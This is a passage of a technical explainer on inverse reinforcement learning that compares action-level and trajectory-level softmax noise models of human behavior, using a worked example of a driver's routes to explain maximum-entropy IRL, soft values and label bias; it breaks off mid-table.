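# Action-level and trajectory-level Boltzmann noise in models of long sequences of human behavior

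## Reward, trajectories and the softmax rule

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from that person's behavior. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as driving, and scientists use it to study what people and animals want. Because people make mistakes, the method needs an assumption about how their behavior departs from the best behavior. A common choice is the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics under which better options are exponentially more likely than worse ones. Most behavior is a long sequence of choices, and researchers have applied the formula either to each action separately or to the whole sequence at once.

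### A driver crossing a town

A driver goes from home to the station every morning. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations she can be in, and its *actions* are the choices open to her in each. At home she can take the bridge or the ring road. If she takes the bridge, she reaches a church after 4 minutes, where she can go straight on (6 more minutes) or turn off through the market (8 more minutes). The ring road has no turnings, but it has a level crossing. That drive takes 11 minutes on four days out of five, and 21 minutes when a train holds her up. *Transitions* are the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, here 0.8 for an open crossing and 0.2 for a closed one.

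Each step also carries a *reward*. If she cares only about time, her reward is minus the minutes spent. Real applications have a similar structure but are larger. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves from one segment to the next). They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors on the way to a destination, where the negative rewards stop.

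A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. The route over the bridge and straight on has a return of −10, and the route over the bridge and through the market has a return of −12. The ring road has a return of −11 or −21, depending on the train. Many models also *discount* rewards by multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ to the power t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the best route would have a return of −4 + 0.9 × (−6) = −9.4. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The drive to the station does end, so the numbers below are not discounted.

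A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability for every action and the transition probability for every move. If the driver takes the ring road on 30% of mornings, the trajectory with the closed crossing has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

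Later sections rely mostly on two more quantities. The first is the *optimal action value*, Q*, which is the expected return from taking an action now and acting perfectly afterwards. It obeys a recursion in which an action's value is the expected reward of the next step plus the (discounted) value of the best action in the state that follows. So the bridge is worth −4 + max(−6, −8) = −10, and the ring road is worth 0.8 × (−11) + 0.2 × (−21) = −13. The bridge's value assumes that the driver takes the good road beyond the church, even if this particular driver sometimes misses it.

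*Regret* is the return lost relative to the best possible behavior. If she chooses the ring road, her expected regret is 3 minutes. A policy also has a regret. If she takes the bridge on 70% of mornings and goes straight on at the church nine times in ten, her expected return is 0.7 × (−10.2) + 0.3 × (−13) = −11.04, so her regret is 1.04 minutes a trip. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir call this gap policy loss and use it to judge how well a machine performs after learning a reward from someone else's behavior.

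### Why a learner needs a noise model

The learner sees the turns and has to work back to the reward. In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, it starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each one, and multiplies the two:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The result is a probability distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution because behavior seldom contains enough information to identify a single reward. For example, a person who keeps returning to a place may value the place itself or something she can reach from it. The maximum-likelihood version returns only the reward that makes the observed behavior most probable. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their drivers' preferences this way.

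Chance in the environment mostly drops out of the Bayesian calculation because it doesn't depend on what the person wants. A train closes a level crossing just as often whatever the driver's reward is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the transition probabilities therefore appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior and cancel. Apart from the prior, the learner's conclusions about the driver then depend only on the likelihood, which is the probability of her actions given her reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the likelihood as replaceable, so a different account of human error changes the likelihood but not the rest of the framework.

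The simplest model of behavior assumes that people never err. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list perfect behavior as one of the three standard assumptions in the field, but say it is often unrealistic. Suppose the driver cares only about minutes, and the learner watches her at the church on twenty mornings. Nineteen times she goes straight on, but once, distracted, she turns off through the market. A perfect driver with her reward would never make that turn, so the model assigns probability zero to the turn and to any record that contains it. The learner therefore rules out the true reward, and no prior or amount of good driving afterwards can restore it.

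A reward that favors the market is ruled out as well, since it gives probability zero to the other nineteen mornings. The only rewards left are those that make the two roads exactly equal, such as a reward of zero everywhere. So the learner infers that a driver who took the faster road nineteen times out of twenty doesn't care which road she takes.

Ziebart and colleagues also criticize methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Often no such reward exists, because the person behaved imperfectly or the learner's model of the world leaves out something that mattered to her. A *noise model* avoids this problem by giving every action some probability and better actions more of it. Gleave and Toyer stress that any set of demonstrations then has positive probability, even if only a trivial reward would make it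 perfectly optimal.

"Noise" is a loose word for these departures from the best choice. Some are lapses of attention. Others only look like mistakes because the learner doesn't know, for example, that a street was closed. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) add habit as another cause. A person crossing a city may consider only a taxi or walking, because those have worked well before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though that might be fastest. If she takes the taxi, they don't want a learner to conclude that she likes taxi rides for their own sake.

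### The softmax rule for one choice

When someone chooses among options with values u(1), u(2) and so on, the softmax rule gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(β u(i)) / Σ exp(β u(j)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly choices favor higher value. At zero every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the best option takes all the probability.

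The driver at the church has one choice left, worth −6 or −8. With β = 1 per minute the two weights are exp(−6) ≈ 0.00248 and exp(−8) ≈ 0.00034, so she goes straight on with probability 0.00248 / 0.00282, or about 88%. Other values of β give:

| β (per minute) | Straight on | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values, so if β is the same, a 2-minute detour is as likely at the end of a 10-minute drive as at the end of a 10-hour one.

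This lets the learner favor the true reward despite the one bad morning. With β = 1, a driver who cares only about minutes produces the record of nineteen good mornings and one bad one with probability 0.881¹⁹ × 0.119, about 0.011. A driver who is indifferent between the roads produces it with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If the two rewards started out equally plausible, the odds in favor of the true one are now roughly 11,000 to 1.

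The formula is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. According to a textbook chapter by the economist Kenneth Train, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 by assuming the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If that holds, each option has a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to its weight. Writing the weight as exp(β u) gives the softmax.

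Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 from the opposite assumption, that each person picks what is best for her. Economists call the result the *logit* model. Her utility has one part that the analyst can see and another that he can't, and he treats the hidden part as random. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities are a softmax, with β inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden part. For β = 1 per minute, the hidden part of each option's utility has a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for their Nobel prize, contrasts the psychologists' view that individual choice is itself probabilistic with McFadden's view that it is deterministic and the randomness represents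 what the analyst doesn't know. So the same formula can describe a driver who errs or one who knows better than her observer, and the observer can't tell which she is from her choices at the church.

The rule has had some success with single choices. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that his team used logit models to forecast ridership on BART, San Francisco's rail system, before it opened. They predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits that this was partly luck. The team had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus, and we can't tell from a single total whether the errors behind it cancelled.

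The rule's best-known weakness follows from Luce's assumption. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that adding a close copy of an existing option ought to draw choices mainly from the original, but under the softmax it draws from every option in proportion to its share. Suppose the road straight on from the church has two identical lanes, and the learner counts them as separate options. With β = 1, the market's share falls from 12% to about 6%, though the driver hasn't changed. The predictions therefore depend on what the learner counts as one option. This matters little at a crossing with two turnings, but more when the options are whole routes through a town, because these are far more numerous and often differ by a single side street.

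Analysts can infer only the product of β and the values from choices, as Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, so doubling a driver's reward and halving β leaves the driver's behavior unchanged. For this reason, they often set β to 1, and the scale of the rewards they infer is then meaningful only relative to the noise. Names for the parameter also vary. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) divide by a parameter λ, so larger values mean more randomness, but they call λ an inverse temperature.

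### One choice or a whole sequence

When a task consists of a single choice with a certain outcome, there is only one way to apply the softmax, because the trajectory is just the action and its return is the action's Q*. When there are several choices, there are two ways to apply it. *Action-level noise* applies the softmax separately at every step, with Q* as the value of each action. *Trajectory-level noise* applies it once, to complete trajectories, with the return as the value of each. The resulting behavior can diverge over many choices, and the question is how much it diverges and which model more closely resembles human behavior.

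The answer matters because a learner uses the noise model to tell whether a departure from the best route is an error or a preference. If the model gives accidental detours too low a probability, the learner will wrongly infer that the driver likes the market.

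## Noise added at each action

Under action-level noise, an analyst first computes Q* for every action in every state and then applies the softmax in each state separately:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b that the person could take in state s. To find how probable a whole record of behavior is, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the actions in it:

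P(actions | reward) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ)

### From action values to a likelihood

With β = 1 per minute, the driver at home compares the bridge, worth −10, with the ring road, worth −13, and takes the bridge 95.3% of the time. At the church she goes straight on 88.1% of the time. Multiplying these, and including the chance of a train, gives the probability of every trajectory:

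| Trajectory | Minutes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, straight on | 10 | 0.953 × 0.881 | 83.9% |
| Bridge, market | 12 | 0.953 × 0.119 | 11.4% |
| Ring road, crossing open | 11 | 0.047 × 0.8 | 3.8% |
| Ring road, crossing closed | 21 | 0.047 × 0.2 | 0.9% |

The market route is three times as likely as the ring road with an open crossing, even though it is slower. The driver can choose the ring road but can't control whether the crossing is open, and the ring road takes 13 minutes on average.

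Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on this likelihood in 2007. They read β (their α) as the learner's confidence in the person's ability to pick good actions, and they make two assumptions about her. The first is that she is trying to maximize her total reward, so she isn't trying out roads to see where they go. The second is that her policy is *stationary*, so it doesn't change over time or in response to what has already happened. Stationarity lets the learner multiply the probabilities of her actions, because it implies that missing her turn on Monday makes the driver neither more nor less likely to miss it on Tuesday. This assumption fails for a newcomer who is still learning the streets and for anyone who slips into a habit.

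The denominator of the softmax depends on the reward, so leaving it out can change which reward fits a choice better. When the driver goes straight on at the church, the softmax gives that choice a probability of 88% under a reward that counts minutes and 50% under one that makes both roads worth 0. Without the denominators, the scores are exp(−6) and exp(0), so the second reward scores about 400 times higher, because it assigns higher values to both roads. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their algorithm runs quickly leaves the denominators out, which would be correct only if they were the same for every reward.

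The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to solve the whole decision problem to find Q* for each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm reduces this work by moving through the possible rewards in small steps. It keeps the optimal policy from one step to the next and updates it only when a change in the reward makes another action better. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. The demonstrators were two programs, one that had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither drew its errors from a softmax, so the method seems to tolerate some mismatch in the noise model, but the tests involved no people.

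Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the softmax over Q* one of the field's most common models of behavior. *Showing versus Doing* uses it to describe people who are simply doing a task, and compares them with people who are also teaching. Participants crossed a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who played only for points took efficient routes. Others knew that a partner would watch their moves to learn which colors were safe, and they detoured over safe colored tiles and sometimes looped between them. A learner that assumes these people are only trying to score must treat the loops as either mistakes or signs that the tiles are worth visiting. In this case the misreading did little harm, and a standard learning algorithm did better with the demonstrations meant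 for teaching.

### Planning as if there will be no more mistakes

Action-level noise relies on Q*, so it describes a person who errs now but values each action as if she will never err again. The driver takes the slower road at the church on 12% of her trips over the bridge, so her bridge trips average 10.24 minutes. When she chooses a route at home, she still counts the bridge route as 10 minutes.

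A quarter of a minute hardly matters, but suppose the bridge route still took 10 minutes at best and had twenty junctions, each with a wrong turn that added 2 minutes. She would take each wrong turn 12% of the time and lose about 4.8 minutes in all, so the bridge would take 14.8 minutes on average, longer than the ring road's 13. Under action-level noise she would still choose the bridge on 95% of mornings, however often she had arrived late, because its Q* would still be −10.

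*Self-aware action-level noise* removes this blind spot by computing values under the person's own noisy policy, π:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q^π(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q^π(s, b))

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward of the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and E averages over chance. This recursion averages the values of the next actions, weighted by how often the person will take each one, whereas the recursion for Q* uses the value of the best next action. The policy and the values depend on each other, so a solution is a *fixed point*, a policy whose values give the same policy back when put through the softmax.

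If a task never returns to an earlier state, the analyst can solve the equations by working backwards from the end. The driver makes her last choice at the church, so her choice probabilities there stay the same, but reaching the church is now worth −6.24 instead of −6 because she may make an error there. At home, the bridge is now worth −10.24, and she takes it on 94% of mornings instead of 95%. With the twenty junctions, the bridge would be worth −14.8, and she would take it on only 15%. The two versions agree when only one choice remains or when β is high enough that errors are very rare, but they can differ greatly when the driver is likely to make many later errors.

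Tasks in which a person can return to an earlier point are harder to model, because the value of a junction then depends on what she does when she returns to it, and more than one policy may satisfy the equations. Cundy and Filan, who define both versions, acknowledge this but report no trouble from it in practice.

Cognitive scientists adopted the self-aware version early, while studying how people infer each other's goals. They call this inference *inverse planning* because the observer uses Bayes' rule to invert a model of how goals lead to actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) defines the value of a state as the expected cost of reaching the goal under the same softmax policy that the value helps to determine. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives the full equation, without discounting.

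In experiments from 2007, people watched "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each one was heading for. A model that assumed a single fixed goal had to treat every detour as noise, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.83 at best. The correlation reached 0.98 when the model also allowed the alien to change its goal on the way. Observers who saw a large detour seem to have inferred that the alien had changed its mind rather than that it moved very erratically. A learner that considers too few goals can therefore mistake purposeful behavior for noise.

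In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) explain why adjusting β can't make up for this. A high β fits the shortest paths very well and wandering ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. Their experiments, like those of 2007, measured how observers expect others to behave, which may differ from how people actually behave. Baker and colleagues suggest that our intuitive picture of other people's planning could be simpler than the planning itself, and they leave the comparison to later work.

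Economists use the self-aware version for games. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one, and each player accounts for everyone's errors when computing expected payoffs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the idea in 1998 to games in which players move in turn. Their *agent form* treats one player at two different decisions as two separate agents, so at the first decision she accounts for the mistakes she may make at the second, as well as her opponent's. With only one player and the usual softmax choice rule, the equilibrium condition is the self-aware equation above.

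The same equation arises naturally in *probabilistic programming*, where researchers write a model as a program that makes random choices. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues, builds an agent from a function that picks an action by softmax. To compute an action's value, the program has to predict what the agent will do next, which it does by calling the same noisy function again.

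It isn't clear which version is more accurate. A driver who has often got lost in the old town learns to go around it, as the self-aware version predicts. But that version also requires her to know her own error rate at junctions she hasn't reached yet, which is a strong assumption about someone who can't reliably take the correct turn.

### Discounting and distant goals

When the reward is far away, discounting shrinks the differences between action values, which determine the softmax probabilities. Suppose someone walks along a line toward a goal worth 1, with no other rewards, γ = 0.95 and β = 20. If she is d steps away, a step toward the goal has Q* = 0.95^(d−1) and a step away from it has Q* = 0.95^(d+1). The difference is 0.0975 × 0.95^(d−1), which halves with about every 13.5 steps farther from the goal.

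| Steps from the goal | Gap in Q* | Chance of stepping toward it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.079 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.037 | 68% |
| 50 | 0.008 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 50% |

At 50 steps from the goal, she moves almost at random, getting about one step closer for every thirteen she takes. People walking to a shop ten minutes away don't usually start by pacing back and forth. No single β makes her equally reliable at both distances. Raising β to 200 would bring her back to an 83% chance of stepping toward the goal at 50 steps, but at 5 steps she would then go the wrong way only about once in eight million steps.

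The trouble comes from describing the task as a discounted prize. If she instead receives a penalty of 1 for each step until she arrives, with no discounting, a step toward the goal is always worth 2 more than a step away, and she is equally reliable at every distance. The inverse-planning experiments used penalties of this kind. Walking straight to the goal is best under both descriptions, but under action-level noise they predict very different mistakes.

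Multiplying by γ at every step is called *exponential* discounting. Q* relies on the fact that, under exponential discounting, a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Skalse and Abate point out that no other form of discounting guarantees this, and that behavioral research better supports *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt).

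In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a utility of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. Buying the membership is therefore worth 1 if she expects to exercise and −1 if she foresees that she won't, so it has no single "optimal" value. As with the twenty junctions, the analyst has to decide how well the person predicts her own later behavior, but here that behavior comes from a change of preference rather than an error.

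### What counts as one action

An analyst modeling someone's walk down a corridor has to choose how to divide it into actions, and under action-level noise that choice affects the predictions.

Suppose she is 10 meters from a door in a long corridor. Each meter she walks costs 1, nothing is discounted, and β is 0.8 per unit of cost. The analyst lets her step toward the door or away from it, but has to choose how long a step is. If it is 1 meter, the two directions differ in value by 2, and she steps toward the door 83% of the time. If it is 10 centimeters, they differ by only 0.2, and she does so 54% of the time. Because she goes back and forth more, she walks much farther before she gets there:

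| Length of one step | Steps toward the door | Average distance walked | Average distance walked, self-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 83% | 15 m | 13 m |
| 0.5 m | 69% | 26 m | 17 m |
| 0.1 m | 54% | 125 m | 36 m |

As the steps shrink toward zero, she stops making progress. The effect is weaker in the self-aware version. A walker who knows that she wanders expects a step in the wrong direction to take a long time to undo, so she takes such steps less often. (With the twenty junctions, self-awareness changed which route the driver chose but not how often she took a wrong turn, because each wrong turn still added 2 minutes to the trip.) The analyst can cancel the effect in the Q* version by doubling β whenever the steps are half as long. A β fitted with one step length therefore doesn't carry over to another, and two studies can report very different values of β for equally careful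 people. Under action-level noise, a path's probability also depends on how many forks lie along it, an effect called label bias.

People may not choose one step at a time. Cundy and Filan model a person as choosing among *options*, which are familiar routines several steps long, as well as single moves. In one example, a taxi driver who wants to reach a place near her work drives to work first, because she knows the way, and then goes one block west. A learner that treats every move as a separate choice has to explain each inefficient turn on the way as a new error or a liking for that street, while a learner that treats driving to work as one option has to explain only a single, slightly inefficient choice.

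The learner's data record the moves but not where one option ended and another began. Cundy and Filan therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of cutting the observed path into options, using self-aware values for each choice. They tested this on records of Wikispeedia, a game in which people click from one Wikipedia article to another in search of a target page. It predicted the players' targets much better than a model that treated every click as a separate choice. The method can take a lot of computation, because the number of ways to cut a path can grow exponentially with the number of places that the options lead to, and people can make almost any place the destination of a routine.

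## Noise over whole trajectories

Trajectory-level noise applies the softmax once, to the complete path from start to finish. If R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and every action has a certain outcome, then

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β R) over every trajectory the person could have taken. Two routes with the same return are equally likely, however many junctions lie along them. (With random transitions, each weight also includes the transition probabilities, which makes the model predict too much risk-taking.)

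Suppose the railway has closed, so the ring road always takes 13 minutes. Under trajectory-level noise with β = 1 per minute, the driver's three routes have weights exp(−10), exp(−12) and exp(−13). She drives over the bridge and straight ahead on 84.4% of mornings, through the market on 11.4%, and around the ring road on 4.2%. Action-level noise gives 83.9%, 11.4% and 4.7%. With a road network this small, it would take thousands of mornings to tell the two models apart.

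### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula from the information available to a learner, without any theory of how people make mistakes. They describe each road by *features*, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner computes the average total of each feature over many observed trips. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that matching these averages gives the learner the same expected return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, because expected return is the weighted sum of the expected totals. But many distributions over routes have the same averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

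Suppose minutes are the only feature, and the driver's trips average 10.35 minutes. All three rows below fit:

| Straight on (10 min) | Market (12 min) | Ring road (13 min) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% | 0% | 11.8% | 0.36 |
| 82.3% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 |
| 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.52 |

The first row implies that she never uses the market and the second that she never uses the ring road, but the average supports neither claim. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which here is the third row. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

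To find it in general, the learner maximizes the entropy under two constraints. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the expected feature totals Σ P(τ) f(τ) must equal the observed ones. Attaching a multiplier η to the first constraint and a multiplier θ for each feature to the second, and setting the derivative for each P(τ) to zero, gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + η = 0, so P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z.

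This is the trajectory-level softmax, with the multipliers θ in place of the reward weights. The learner therefore treats θ as the person's preferences, with β absorbed into its scale. In the example, θ is −1 per minute.

Gleave and Toyer mention a second argument, from game theory. The maximum entropy distribution minimizes the learner's worst-case expected log loss when an adversary may pick any true distribution that fits the observed totals. Both arguments are about how to predict with limited information, so neither is evidence about human error. A driver who has never thought of the market would match the first row of the table, not the third.

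### Adding up routes without listing them

The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of a task. On the bridge route with twenty junctions and two choices at each, the driver already has more than a million ways through. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards. They give the destination a weight of 1, and every other state the weight

Z(s) = Σ exp(β r(s, a)) Z(s′),

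where the sum runs over the actions available in s, and s′ is the state each one leads to. The weight of a state is then the total of exp(β × return) over every way of finishing from there. At the church it is exp(−6) + exp(−8) = 0.00281. At home, the bridge contributes exp(−4) × 0.00281 = 0.0000515 and the ring road contributes exp(−13) = 0.0000023. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities of the driver's first choice, 95.8% and 4.2%. For the twenty junctions, the backward pass needs twenty sums of two terms each. In a network with loops the total can fail to converge, because the number of routes is infinite.

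A forward pass then counts visits. All trips start at home, 95.8% of them reach the church, and 88.1% of those go straight on. Multiplying the expected use of each road by its minutes gives an average trip of 10.35 minutes, which the learner compares with the average of the real trips. If the real average were 11 minutes, the predicted trips would be too short, so the learner would lower the penalty per minute and run both passes again.

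The gap between observed and expected totals is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the same procedure finds the weights that make the observed trips most probable. When transitions are deterministic, the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

### The same model as a step-by-step policy

The backward pass already produced a probability for each turn, which suggests that a softmax over whole routes is also a rule for choosing one action at a time. To see this, define the *soft value* of a state as V(s) = (1/β) log Z(s). The recursion for the weights becomes

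Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)).

This recursion takes a log-sum-exp over actions, whereas an ordinary optimal value takes the maximum. With β = 1, the log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*). The church, for example, has an optimal value of −6 and a soft value of −5.87.

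Now let the driver choose each action with probability exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V(s)]), which is the softmax over soft values. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of these, so the exponents add:

β Σ [Q_soft(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = β Σ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

Every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Only the rewards, the soft value of the destination (which is zero) and the soft value of the start remain:

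P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / exp(β V(s₀)).

Since exp(β V(s₀)) is Z, this is exactly the trajectory-level model. The driver's numbers agree, because 0.958 × 0.881 = 0.844.

A driver who decides turn by turn, using soft values, produces the same records as one who draws a whole route from the softmax and then follows it, so the trajectory-level model doesn't require anyone to compare complete routes before leaving home. Transport researchers use this model too. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) observes that the model originally described a fixed choice among whole paths, although the model's equations are written link by link.

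For the cancellation to hold, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, require transitions to be deterministic, rewards to add up without discounting, and the traveler to be certain of arriving. With discounting, the next soft value enters as γV(sₜ₊₁) and no longer cancels V(sₜ₊₁). Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, but the resulting trajectory weights don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities.

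An analyst can instead keep the trajectory formula and put the discounted return into it. The implied policy then changes over time, because the inverse temperature at step t is βγᵗ. With β = 1 and γ = 0.95, a driver who reaches the church at the start of her trip goes straight on 88% of the time, while one who reaches the same church after twenty steps goes straight on only 67% of the time. There is no obvious reason why people would become careless at that rate. Papers that use "the Boltzmann model" with discounting may therefore mean either of two models.

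### No memory of past errors

Since the trajectory-level model is a policy, the next action depends only on the current state. The model therefore can't link one error to another, even though it treats behavior as a choice over whole trajectories. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows this with the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, though route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the person's reward, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with as much confidence as before.

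Treating the whole week as one trajectory still leaves each day's route independent of the others, the same defect that action-level noise has. The week's return is the sum of the daily returns, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the week's probability is a product of one factor per day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the softmax to policies, so a person who takes route A once is probably following a policy that will take it again.

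The defect does more harm when the observer doesn't know the reward. Four trips along route A are very improbable as independent mistakes, so an observer using either model will tend to conclude that the person likes something about route A, even if they take it only out of habit.

### The best continuation or all of them

Both models are therefore softmax policies without memory, and they differ only in how they score an action. Action-level noise uses the value of the best continuation, while trajectory-level noise uses a total over all continuations.

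Alternatives that are worse than the best still add to the total. The soft value of the church, −5.87, is her expected return from there, allowing for her errors (−6.24), plus the entropy of her choice (0.37). A soft value is always the expected return under the noisy policy plus 1/β times the entropy of all future choices. Gleave and Toyer therefore describe the modeled person as someone who maximizes return plus a bonus for randomizing.

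With only one junction ahead, the bonus is worth about 22 seconds. It matters much more on the bridge route with twenty junctions. Trips over it average 14.8 minutes under every version of the noise, but the versions disagree about whether she will go that way at all:

| Noise model | Score of the bridge | Score of the ring road | Chance of taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | −10 | −13 | 95% |
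| Self-aware action-level | −14.8 | −13 | 15% |
| Trajectory-level | −7.5 | −13 | 99.6% |

Each junction lowers the bridge's score by 0.24 minutes in the self-aware version and raises it by 0.13 minutes under trajectory-level noise. The trajectory-level score of −7.5 is better than the score of any trip the driver could make. The self-aware driver avoids a confusing district because she expects to get lost there, whereas the trajectory-level driver is drawn to it because there are many ways through.

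### When the two models agree

Adding the same number to the score of every action in a state leaves the softmax unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a learner therefore can't distinguish rewards that differ only by such shifts. This invariance also gives a test for whether the noise model matters.

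The action-level model scores an action by r + V*(s′) and the trajectory-level model scores it by r + V(s′), where V* is the optimal value and V is the soft value. If V − V* is the same for every state the person could reach next, the two models give each action the same probability. They therefore agree throughout a task if, at each time, V − V* is the same in every reachable state, even if it changes from one time to the next.

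This condition holds at each of the twenty junctions, because the same number of junctions remain whichever way the driver turns, and each of those adds 0.13 to the gap. It fails at home, because the gap is 2.5 beyond the bridge and zero on the ring road.

It holds exactly in one important family of problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and costs are quadratic. Suppose a driver is x meters from the center of her lane and moves sideways by u, which puts her at x + u. Each step costs x² + u², and her final position costs its own square. At the last step,

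Q*(x, u) = −x² − u² − (x + u)² = −1.5x² − 2(u + x/2)².

The best move takes her halfway back to the center. Any other move loses twice the square of its distance from the best one, wherever she is in the lane. Because u can be any number, the softmax uses an integral instead of a sum and gives a normal distribution centered on the best move, with variance 1/(4β). The integral of exp(−2β(u + x/2)²) over u doesn't depend on x, so the soft value is −1.5x² plus a constant.

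One step earlier, the driver faces another quadratic problem whose values are all shifted by that constant. The shift doesn't affect her choice, and the same argument applies to every earlier step. The argument relies on Kang's proof that adding a constant to every entry of a log-sum-exp adds the same constant to the result.

Both models give the same predictions when fitted to such a task, but this agreement depends on unlimited movement in a uniform space. Obstacles, forks in the road, and kerbs that rule out some moves near the edge all make the gap depend on x.

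### Three roads from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with three roads from A to B that all have the same reward. Roads 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then split, while road 3 leaves A separately. Under trajectory-level noise, each road has probability 1/3. Under action-level noise, the two first moves from A have equal Q*, so the traveler takes each half the time. A traveler on the shared stretch then takes each branch of the fork half the time. Road 3 therefore has probability 1/2, and roads 1 and 2 have probability 1/4 each.

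With soft values, the shared stretch scores (log 2)/β higher at the first step because it leads to two continuations. This doubles its weight, so the traveler takes it two times out of three.

This dependence on forks is the label bias mentioned earlier. The name comes from work on labeling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, where models that normalize probabilities one step at a time have the same problem. Paths compete for probability only with others at the same fork, not with paths that branched off earlier. Ziebart and colleagues add that the probabilities change on the journey from B back to A. If the three roads meet only at B, a traveler starting there takes each of the three a third of the time, though the roads and their costs have not changed.

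The bias can also make a worse route the most probable one. Suppose a bypass takes 11 minutes and has no turnings, while three forks in a row through an old town offer eight routes of 10 minutes each. With β = 1:

| Noise model | Bypass | Each route through the old town | Old town in total |
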